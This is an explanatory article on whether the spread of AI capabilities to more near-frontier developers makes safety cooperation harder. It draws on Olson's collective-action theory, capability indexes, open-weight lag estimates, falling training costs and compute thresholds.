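# Capability diffusion and the growing number of frontier AI developers: does it threaten cooperation?

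## Why would more AI developers make cooperation harder?

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the world's most capable artificial intelligence systems. The frontier is the highest level of capability that any model has reached at a given date. Another developer's lag is the time since the frontier was at the level its best model has now reached. A developer is near-frontier if its lag is at most twelve months. Capability diffusion is the spread of a capability from the first developer that had it to others, and it increases the number of near-frontier developers.

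Many proposals for making AI safer need developers to cooperate, and some people are hopeful because only a few developers lead the field. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, asked why coordination should be difficult when four of the people caught up in the race themselves say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk. Others worry that diffusion will take this advantage away. Dziuda, a professor at the Harris School of Public Policy, said in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*: "The more firms you have, the riskier the race becomes." The economist Mancur Olson (1965) made the general form of this argument in *The Logic of Collective Action*, which held that small groups provide themselves with shared goods more readily than large ones. If this also holds for AI, agreements that a few laboratories and governments could once have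 made will become harder to reach and to keep as the field grows.

### What the developers would be cooperating on

Slower development is one shared good. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development. The signatories thought that AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They also wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people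 intend.

A safety finding by one laboratory, such as how attackers get past a model's safeguards, is also useful to every other laboratory. *FMF Information Sharing* describes an agreement that member firms of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", such as help with biological weapons. The forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026 the firms had exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards), among other things.

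Developers can also keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic revealed in April 2026 that Claude Mythos, a model it had not released, had learned to find and exploit security flaws that had gone undetected in widely used software for nearly two decades. If only one company has such a model, it can decide alone who may use it, but once ten companies have one, containment works only if all ten choose to hold back.

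Economists call benefits of this kind public goods. A public good is non-excludable (nobody can keep others from enjoying it) and non-rivalrous (one person's enjoyment leaves no less for the rest). A stable climate is an example. Ocean fish stocks are non-excludable but rivalrous, since a fish that one boat catches is gone for the next. Academic journals are non-rivalrous but excludable, because a publisher can shut out those who do not pay, and are therefore a "club good". *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, applies this standard classification to AI.

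Slower development fits the definition of a public good well because avoiding an AI catastrophe benefits everyone, including developers who refused to slow down. Safety findings fit it only once someone publishes them. Information the Forum's members share in confidence is closer to a club good. This makes cooperation easier because, as de Neufville (2021) explains in *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, individual and common interests tend to align when a group can reserve a benefit for those who contribute.

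Where a group cannot do that, its members can free-ride, enjoying the shared benefit while leaving others to provide it. Blomquist and colleagues expect this in AI safety. A company pays for its own safety measures but receives only part of the benefit, so it has a reason to invest too little and rely on what others invest.

### Olson's argument

Olson used an analogy from markets to challenge the assumption, held by many social scientists before him, that people with a common interest will act on it. All the firms in a competitive industry would like a higher price, and they could have one if they all produced less. But a single small firm that cuts its output loses sales and barely moves the price. So every firm keeps producing and the price falls, even though the firms understand their common interest.

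Whether it pays depends on a comparison that fits on one line. Let V be the value of a shared good to the whole group, C the cost of providing it, and F the fraction of the benefit that goes to one particular member. That member gains F × V. If it had to pay the whole bill alone, it would still come out ahead when

F × V > C, or equivalently F > C / V.

Suppose a good is worth 100 to a group and costs 20. With four equal members, each gains 25, so any one of them could pay the full 20 and still be 5 better off, and somebody probably will. With ten equal members, each gains 10, so a member that paid alone would lose 10. None does, although the group as a whole would have been 80 better off. Only the number of members sharing the benefit differs between the two cases, and the break-even point is five.

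Equal shares are a simplification that matters, because a group of ten with unequal shares can do better than a group of six with equal shares. If one of the ten members receives 30 of the 100, that member will pay for the good and the other nine will enjoy it free. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and thought it helped explain why large countries carry so much of the cost of alliances such as NATO.

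Small groups fall short too. Suppose the four equal members already have their good, and an improvement would cost 20 more and be worth 60 more to the group. Each member would gain 15, which is less than the cost, so none will buy it alone, and the group misses a net gain of 40. Olson claimed that small groups usually provide too little and that large groups provide even less, or nothing.

Olson therefore distinguished three kinds of group. In a *privileged* group, at least one member gains enough from the good to provide it even if it must provide all of it alone. In an *intermediate* group, no member gains that much, but the group is small enough that each member notices whether the others contribute, and the good is provided only if the members can organise. In a *latent* group, nobody notices whether any one member contributes, and the good isn't provided without coercion or a reward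 that goes only to contributors. Taxes are a familiar example of coercion, and Olson observed that no major modern state has managed to support itself on voluntary payments. There is no fixed size at which one kind of group becomes another, since this depends on the good, how unequal the members are and what they can see of each other.

### The argument with AI developers in it

In this theory, cooperation is harder in larger groups because each member gets a smaller share of the benefits, defection is harder to notice, and bargaining takes more effort. All three problems also arise among AI developers, though in somewhat different forms.

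A developer that slows down loses customers and its lead, while everyone benefits from the reduction in risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of this problem in which each of N equal laboratories counts only 1/N of the danger that its own speed adds, so the share falls from a third with three laboratories to a tenth with ten. The laboratories therefore race, meaning that they develop AI faster, or with less safety work, than they would jointly choose. In Gan's illustrative scenario, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They would take 69 months under a common rule that limits all of them at once.

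Shrinking shares explain only part of that difference. The laboratories in the model also compete for a commercial prize that favours early arrival, which Olson's simple inequality leaves out. In the version where full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, the prize accounts for about 65 percent of the extra risk from racing, averaged over the two orders in which Gan removes the two forces. These figures depend on assumed inputs and are not forecasts, but they suggest that what developers compete for deserves at least as much concern as how many of them there are.

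The test F × V > C also assumes that one member can provide the good for everybody, but no laboratory can provide slower development on its own. When one laboratory in Gan's model adopts the cooperative pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, so it gives up its lead for a fraction of the benefit. Even three or four developers are therefore at best an intermediate group for slower development. They could well be a privileged group for safety findings, since one firm can pay for the research and publish it. Amodei (2026) relies on this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which describes a "race to the top" in which other companies adopt the safety techniques that one of them has made public.

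In Olson's intermediate group, a member that stops contributing visibly raises the burden on the rest, who may then stop as well, and the fear of this can keep everyone contributing. In a large group, one missing contribution makes no difference to anybody. A secret project to build a dangerous model, however, makes a great deal of difference however many developers there are, and a larger number of developers lowers the chance that anyone finds out. For now, *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues, a project to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would need the very largest data centres, which outsiders should be able to tell apart from civilian ones. Control gets harder if developers learn to spread such training over many sites, or to do it with much less computing power. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) adds that developers can train models covertly, that anyone who holds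 a model's files can copy them, and that the research goes on in many institutions at once.

Olson defined noticeability by what a group's members actually know under their existing arrangements, so a group that might otherwise be latent can become an intermediate one by improving its reporting. Amodei's proposal that every frontier company admit outside evaluators, with access like that of employees, is one such improvement. Olson doubted that groups could do much to increase noticeability beyond improving information, but information is most of what is missing in the case of AI.

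Bargaining costs are the most straightforward of the three. The members of a group have to find each other, agree on who does what, and staff a monitoring body, and some minimum of this has to happen before they get any of the collective good. Olson thought the total cost rises with the number of members even if the cost per member does not. If every pair of members had to settle terms, four members would need 6 settlements and ten would need 45. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) evidently takes this into account. It starts with a governing council of two, the United States and China, and favours limiting the number of parties to keep the agreement responsive and flexible.

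The difficulty of reaching an agreement also depends on how many developers must join. Olson contrasted a lobbying association, which welcomes every new member because each one helps pay, with a cartel, which needs almost every firm in the market because one outsider can take the customers that the members give up. Because the cartel needs almost every firm, any one of them can hold out for most of the gain. An agreement to slow AI development looks more like the cartel, at least while customers go to whoever has the best model. An arrangement for sharing safety research looks more like the association, so a new developer could contribute to it even while threatening an agreement to slow down.

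### How developers are added, and what the argument needs

New developers come within reach of the frontier by several routes:

- Some leading developers release open weights, model parameters that anyone can download, run and modify; since January 2026 the best such models have trailed the closed frontier by four months on average, by Epoch AI's measure.
- Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing with its Claude models, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) recounts.
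- Cheaper computing power, or compute, lowers the bill for any given capability, so that organisations with smaller budgets can afford it.
- Fast followers reproduce a leader's advance within months and usually at lower cost, as several laboratories did after OpenAI released o1, the first of the "reasoning" models.

None of this yet shows that diffusion threatens cooperation. The argument has two premises, and either can be false while the other is true.

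One premise is that the number of *relevant* developers is growing. Amodei already speaks of "a sizable number of actors" able to build powerful AI, but which developers are relevant depends on what the cooperation is meant to achieve. A firm that adapts an open model it downloaded has no influence on how fast the frontier moves, so an agreement on pace need not include it, but it would have to be part of an agreement to contain dangerous capabilities if the model has them. Diffusion could also add many followers but no new leaders. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably cannot catch up by copying, although copying narrows the gap. A count of AI companies would not show how many developers there are at each distance from the frontier.

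The other premise is that cooperation gets harder as the number of developers grows. Later researchers have tested and disputed Olson's link between group size and failure to cooperate, and his theory itself allows large exceptions for unequal groups. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might act as a privileged group in AI safety, setting and enforcing standards for their own reasons, with those standards also protecting everyone else. If a few powers are enough to do this, twenty more small developers would change little. Blomquist and colleagues add, however, that powers acting separately may also intensify the AI race.

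Cooperation can also fail with only two developers. Axios describes the laboratories' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. If the United States and China, or the two leading companies, would race each other anyway, then cooperation was already failing before diffusion added a third developer, and keeping the field small would not make them cooperate.

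## How many developers are at or near the frontier?

Since March 2023, only three companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have had the top model on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a measure of general AI capability. Over the same period, the number of near-frontier developers has grown from about five to at least ten.

### Counting by capability

The research group Epoch AI builds the index by combining results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) explains the statistics behind it. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The model's expected result on the benchmark is then

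1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get half the points, and the slope determines how sharply results improve as capability rises past that level. Epoch AI estimates all these values together, so it can score a model that hasn't taken every test. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150 on the resulting scale. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024.

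A developer's lag on these scores is based on the date when any other model first scored higher than its best model. The table shows these lags for the end of 2023 and the end of July 2026. The December 2026 column also uses other indexes because some of the newest models lack ECI scores.

| Lag | End of 2023 | End of July 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | OpenAI | Anthropic, OpenAI | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google |
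| 3 to 6 months | none | Moonshot | Moonshot, Amazon |
| 6 to 12 months | Anthropic, Mistral, 01.AI, Google | Google, DeepSeek, Meta, xAI, Alibaba, Z.ai, Thinking Machines, MiniMax | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, xAI, Z.ai |
| Total | about 5 | 11 | at least 10 |

The 2023 total is approximate. OpenAI's GPT-4, released that March, was so far ahead that every other developer's lag is measured from its release, nine and a half months before the end of the year. Meta and Alibaba might also belong in the table, since they had models at about the level of the older GPT-3.5.

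The top three developers in December are the easiest to identify. Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index on 17 November, with GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon third, according to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Both models ahead of Google's were new that month, so Google was less than a month behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) estimated lags of 93 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo on 3 December.

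Ten is a cautious count. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and xAI qualify on their summer models alone, because the frontier did not pass those models' ECI scores until 11 December 2025 or later. Z.ai qualifies because of its cybersecurity results. Thinking Machines and MiniMax drop out only if they have not improved since July, and the index had no scores for Tencent or Xiaomi by then. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reported in July that both companies had models among the five most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

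Six of the ten are American (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Meta and xAI) and four are Chinese (Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai). The French company Mistral was in the 2023 group, but by July 2026 its best model on the index was more than 19 months behind. The number of companies near the frontier has grown while the number of countries has fallen from three to two, which matters if the agreement is between governments.

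### More followers, but only three leaders

OpenAI was alone at the frontier for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus matched GPT-4 on the index. Google first took the lead in March 2025, and no fourth company has led in the twenty months since. But the three are now much closer together. When Google regained the lead with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, OpenAI took it back after 23 days.

A count on any single day can still mislead. At the end of July 2026, Google's best model was almost eight months behind the frontier and also trailed Moonshot's best. By October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, three points below the top model, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Google was still a potential leader in July but hadn't released a new flagship for some months.

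An agreement on pace would need to cover three developers, at least until a follower catches up. Keeping a dangerous capability out of circulation would mean covering ten or more, since any near-frontier developer may have the capability within a year.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Most published estimates of the lag behind the frontier concern open-weight models, because releasing one makes its capabilities available to everyone. The estimates range from about two months to well over a year, and much of the variation comes from differences in how people measure the lag.

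Epoch AI found an average lag of three months, or about 7 points, on the ECI in October 2025. By May 2026 it put the lag at four months and 8 points. The change is too small to show that the gap is widening, because a typical ECI score is uncertain by two or three points either way.

Raschka used a different index, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, and measured each lag on the day a model's weights became public. The lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. These figures show little trend. The lag also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 64 days behind at release to 93 a month later simply because time passed, so an average over time will be longer than the lag at release.

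The lags are longer in cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws and breaking cryptography, with five attempts at each. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also ran models on simulated company networks, including a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on these as a model almost seven months older. AISI's overall estimate of the lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

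That narrowing may not have lasted. AISI found GLM-5.2 comparable to closed models from February 2026 and earlier, but two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made unusually large gains in April. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a cybersecurity version of the ECI to test whether open models had caught up. The best open model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, while Mantell and Stewart report scores of 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview. Six months after the April gains, then, no open model had quite matched them, though some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

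### Why the estimates differ

The answer depends partly on which tasks are compared. A developer can be close to the frontier in coding and far behind in mathematics or hacking, and it may even want to be behind in some areas. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot deliberately reduced its model's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights. If that model had a long lag in hacking, the lag would partly reflect this choice, not just Moonshot's technical limits.

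Older tests can also make followers look closer than they are, because a test can't distinguish between two models that both score near the top. SemiAnalysis compared models on sets of benchmarks from each period and found that DeepSeek-V3 had effectively matched GPT-4o by December 2024, with 94.1 points against 95.5. But OpenAI had released o1 nine days before DeepSeek-V3, and o1 scored almost ten points higher on the ECI.

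Developers can also tune their models to public tests, or train on data that happens to contain the questions. A 2026 comparison across 17 benchmarks found that open models were four to six months behind closed ones on public tests, but eight to ten months behind on tests with private questions. The gap was the time between the first closed model and the first open model to reach a given score on each benchmark, usually measured at every five percentage points. On both kinds of test, it was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and had grown since.

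The private figure is probably the better guide to what a model can do on unfamiliar work, but it can overstate the gap. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside hosting companies instead of the developer's own service, and faulty hosting can lower a model's results. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives an even longer range, 6 to 18 months, as a judgement about the whole history of open models.

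All of these comparisons leave out unreleased models, although the frontier includes them. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* reports that Anthropic employees had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and estimates its ECI score at 161. No publicly available model reached that score until 23 April. The public frontier may therefore have been about two months behind the real one, and lags measured from it would be too short by a similar amount. But followers also have unreleased models, so some of this error cancels out.

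### Kimi K3 and the gap between the United States and China

Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. Its data ended around the start of 2026. In July, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which had 2.8 trillion parameters and was by far the largest open-weight model at the time. Many people wondered whether China had caught up.

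Moonshot's own results seemed to support this. On the 35 benchmarks it published, Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* points out, however, that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, and none tested cybersecurity or serious mathematics. Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which gives 58 percent of its weight to agents and short coding problems, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI.

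The first ECI estimate for Kimi K3 was preliminary, but the score Epoch AI later listed, 157.3, falls between the same two American models and so gives the same range. This range understates the uncertainty. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for Kimi K3 is 154.7 to 159.7, which would put the lag at release anywhere from just under three months to just over seven, even if the American scores were exact.

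Kimi K3 also continued an existing trend of Chinese developers keeping up with a fast-moving frontier, and was not a sudden leap towards it. Between April and July 2026, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.7-Max and Kimi K3 each in turn set a new Chinese record on the index. Each came out 4.4 to 5.2 months after the frontier had passed its score. *On Kimi K3* likewise found that the model's preliminary score was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line.

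Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came closer. It scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index when it launched in October, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, while the best models then available from OpenAI and Google scored 53. For a few weeks, a Chinese company was ahead of two of the three usual leaders on this one index. American companies then released new models, and by 4 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026).

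No Chinese model has led either index, so the first half of Epoch AI's finding still holds. But the seven-month average lag now looks too long for the best Chinese models at release. In 2026, their lag has more often been four to five months on the ECI and about three months or less on the Artificial Analysis indexes. Cybersecurity may be an exception. Axios reports that in May 2026 Dario Amodei put China's lag in the most dangerous cyber capabilities at six to twelve months.

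Extrapolating these trends is risky. Dborin's *Prediction* forecast that a frontier open model would arrive on 3 December 2026, and on that day Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. The trend lines in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* show Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on the ECI.

These lags are also backward-looking. They measure how old the frontier was when a follower reached it, but someone planning an agreement would rather know how long followers will take to reach today's frontier. In the same analysis, the estimate for Mythos Preview was about 11 months on the overall Chinese trend, or just under nine if Moonshot kept up its own pace. That is roughly twice Kimi K3's backward-looking lag.

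### Counting by computing power

Lawmakers often identify frontier developers by the number of operations used to train a model, because they can set that threshold before anyone has tested the model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's frontier AI law sets its threshold at 10^26.

OpenAI crossed the lower threshold with GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train. Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Alibaba have since crossed it too. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 operations for Llama 3.1 405B, but the figure of 1.5 × 10^25 for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is speculative. Google has almost certainly crossed the threshold as well, though Epoch AI lists the training compute of its recent Gemini models as unknown. That makes at least six developers, compared with at least ten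 in the capability count.

The higher threshold, California's, is harder to apply because some compute estimates are speculative or missing. Epoch AI places xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 above the threshold, at 3.5 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Its speculative estimate for GPT-5, the leading model of August 2025, is 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put it below the threshold. Most of the recent Claude models have no estimate.

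Chinese developers explain much of the difference between the two counts. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 5.8 × 10^24 operations, little more than half the European threshold, yet the model was less than six months behind the frontier when it came out in January 2026. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.7 were trained with even less. Falling costs and copying from stronger models help explain how followers stay this close with so little compute. An agreement that defined its members by training compute would include the leaders but could miss several of their closest followers.

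AI chips are much more concentrated than the ability to build a near-frontier model. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, which leaves 18 percent for all other countries. If the four Chinese companies in the December count split China's share equally, each would have about 2.5 percent of the world total. In practice they have less, because other Chinese firms need chips too, though the four companies can also rent computing power abroad.

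Estimated training compute is similarly uneven. GPT-5 took about 16 times as much compute to train as Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, and Grok 4 took more than 100 times as much. A follower also has to keep buying more chips to maintain its position. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, if a developer's purchases stayed flat, its share of new supply would fall by 60 percent in a year. Broadcom, which makes Google's own AI chips, doubled the computing power it shipped in those chips between its second and third fiscal quarters of 2026.

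National totals show where a government could exert control. The United States and China have jurisdiction over about 82 percent of the compute installed since 2022, and all ten companies in the December count are headquartered in one or the other. The totals don't show how much compute each company controls, and a developer such as Anthropic can lead while renting much of its capacity from others.

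## How does cheaper computing bring more developers within reach?

The cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls every year because better chips provide more computing power per dollar, and better algorithms and data reduce the computing power needed. Current estimates imply that these improvements together cut the cost about 15-fold a year, though the true figure could be as low as threefold. This helps followers with small budgets, but it lowers the leaders' costs by the same factor, so the effect on an agreement depends on what the agreement covers.

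### The falling cost of training

Chips account for the smaller part of the fall. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), computing performance per dollar has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. Growth was only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, but performance per dollar then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Some developers also get more for their money than others. At the end of 2025, Google's v6e chip delivered about two and a half times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, partly because Google designs the chip itself and doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin.

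Progress in software is faster but much harder to measure. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of twofold to 50-fold. An older, widely cited estimate is threefold a year, but it covers only 2012 to 2023 and only pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from a large body of text. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found a rate of 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, MIRI identified the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model and measured how fast the compute fell.

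*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three much lower estimates, of about three- to fourfold a year, including a guess Amodei made in 2025. One of the three comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which studied the price of running models, not the compute for training them. Developers publish little about their training compute, so all of these figures are uncertain, and Epoch AI calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Tenfold is still the best single figure, because it accounts for the later stages of training that produce today's reasoning models.

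If the compute needed falls tenfold in a year and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much of it, the cost of training falls by 10 × 1.49, or about 15-fold. The low end of Epoch AI's range, twofold, gives a fall of about threefold. For a capability that costs 1 billion dollars to train today, the difference is enormous:

| Yearly fall in cost | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
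| Threefold | $333 million | $111 million | $37 million |
| 15-fold | $67 million | $4.4 million | $0.3 million |

Older cases are closer to the top row of the table. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that the cost of training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, almost a fourfold fall each year. In 2022 the company Mosaic claimed to have matched GPT-3, a 2020 model that cost at least $4.6 million, for a tenth of the price, which is a fall of a little over threefold a year. The dollar figures in the table cover only the compute for the final training run, and a newcomer also has to pay for staff, data and failed experiments.

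### The price of using a model

Roodman and Bye (September 2026) estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. This estimate resembles the one for training, but it measures the cost of running a finished model on the benchmark's questions. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

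Lower prices for using a model attract more users, but they don't show how many organisations could have trained it. Part of the fall in prices may have nothing to do with technology. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. One explanation they suggest is that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability until competitors arrive.

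Cheaper use helps leading companies as well as followers. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, points out that the leaders' models are getting cheaper to run at any given level of performance, which makes open models less of a threat to them. But customers may not save much. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that the price per completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models use so much more text on each one.

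### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues built a simple model of what falling training costs do to developers with different budgets. A developer invests *i* dollars in compute. The price performance of hardware, f_h, converts the money into a number of operations, and the efficiency of algorithms, f_a, converts the operations into a level of performance *p*:

p = f_a(f_h(i)).

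Both functions improve over time, and this improvement has two effects. The investment needed to reach a given level of performance falls, so more developers can afford to reach it. This is the *access effect*. The performance that a given investment can achieve also rises, which is the *performance effect*.

Suppose that three developers can spend 1 billion dollars on a training run, ten can spend at least 100 million, and a hundred can spend at least 10 million. If a new capability costs 1 billion to train, only three developers can afford it at first. If costs fall 15-fold a year, ten can afford it after about 10 months and a hundred after about 20. If costs fall threefold a year, ten can afford it after a little over two years and a hundred after a little over four. But after one year at the faster rate, the three largest developers can spend the same 1 billion on a model that would have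 cost 15 billion at the start, so these three will probably discover the next capability first.

This version of the model assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from better chips and algorithms, and that developers have only the capabilities of models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax all three. The third is false whenever a leader releases its weights or a follower copies from a leader's model.

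Budgets have risen. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier models grows 3.5-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

We can use these rates to estimate how much a developer must spend to be near-frontier, meaning to match the frontier of twelve months ago. A leading training run costs 3.5 times as much now as it did then. If the cost of repeating that earlier run has since fallen 15-fold, a follower needs only about 2 percent of a leader's current training budget. If it has fallen threefold, the follower needs about 10 percent. Far more companies could afford either amount than could pay for a leading run.

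Staying close to the frontier is harder than getting there. If costs fall 15-fold a year and the leaders increase their budgets 3.5-fold a year, a follower with a flat budget slips almost four months further behind each year. If costs fall only threefold, it slips more than six months. Measured lags have shown little sign of growing this way, so followers must have increased their own spending or benefited from something besides cheaper computing.

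The assumption of equal benefits is also doubtful. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023, and Pilz and colleagues think that leading developers increasingly keep such advances to themselves. Some advances also bring larger benefits to developers with more compute. Epoch AI describes an experiment that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute in a very small training run and 26 times less in a run 30 times larger. If innovations at today's frontier behave the same way, they reduce followers' compute needs by less than leaders', and the 2 percent figure is too low.

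### Why fixed compute thresholds age

A rule against a particular dangerous capability, such as the ability to help design a pathogen, has to cover more developers every year. In the example above, it would cover three developers at first and a hundred within about two to four years. A rule about the newest and most capable models would still cover only the three largest investors.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, found a similar contrast between fixed and moving thresholds when they forecast how many models would exceed different levels of training compute. They projected total spending on compute and assumed that developers would keep dividing it between large and small models as they had from 2017 to 2023. In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had used more than 10^25 operations, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, and two had used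 more than 10^26. By the end of 2028, Kumar and Manning expected 103 to 306 models above the lower threshold and 45 to 148 above the higher one. They expected a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, to cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. These are counts of models, and one developer may release several.

Compute thresholds are set in operations, so cheaper chips don't change what a model below the threshold can do, but more efficient training does. If the compute needed for a capability falls tenfold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in a year. A fixed threshold can therefore miss dangerous models while cheaper chips bring a growing number of harmless ones above it.

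Some leading models already fall below the compute thresholds in state law. New York's threshold is 10^26 FLOPs, the same as California's, according to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026). On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic's largest models could still have used more, as Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June, and that McCandlish wants regulators to consider capabilities and the speed of AI research as well as compute.

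David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOPs, saying this is about 100 times below the compute of leading models and would burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The European Union already uses that threshold and has the same difficulty. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update, as tens of models were about to pass the threshold, but the European Commission had not committed to one.

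Sacks and McCandlish both have a point, because they want the threshold to serve different purposes. A threshold meant to single out the largest investors has to rise as training runs grow, by about fivefold a year at the recent pace, while one meant to keep a fixed capability under control has to fall by about tenfold a year. Lawmakers who want both therefore need either two thresholds or a direct test of capabilities.

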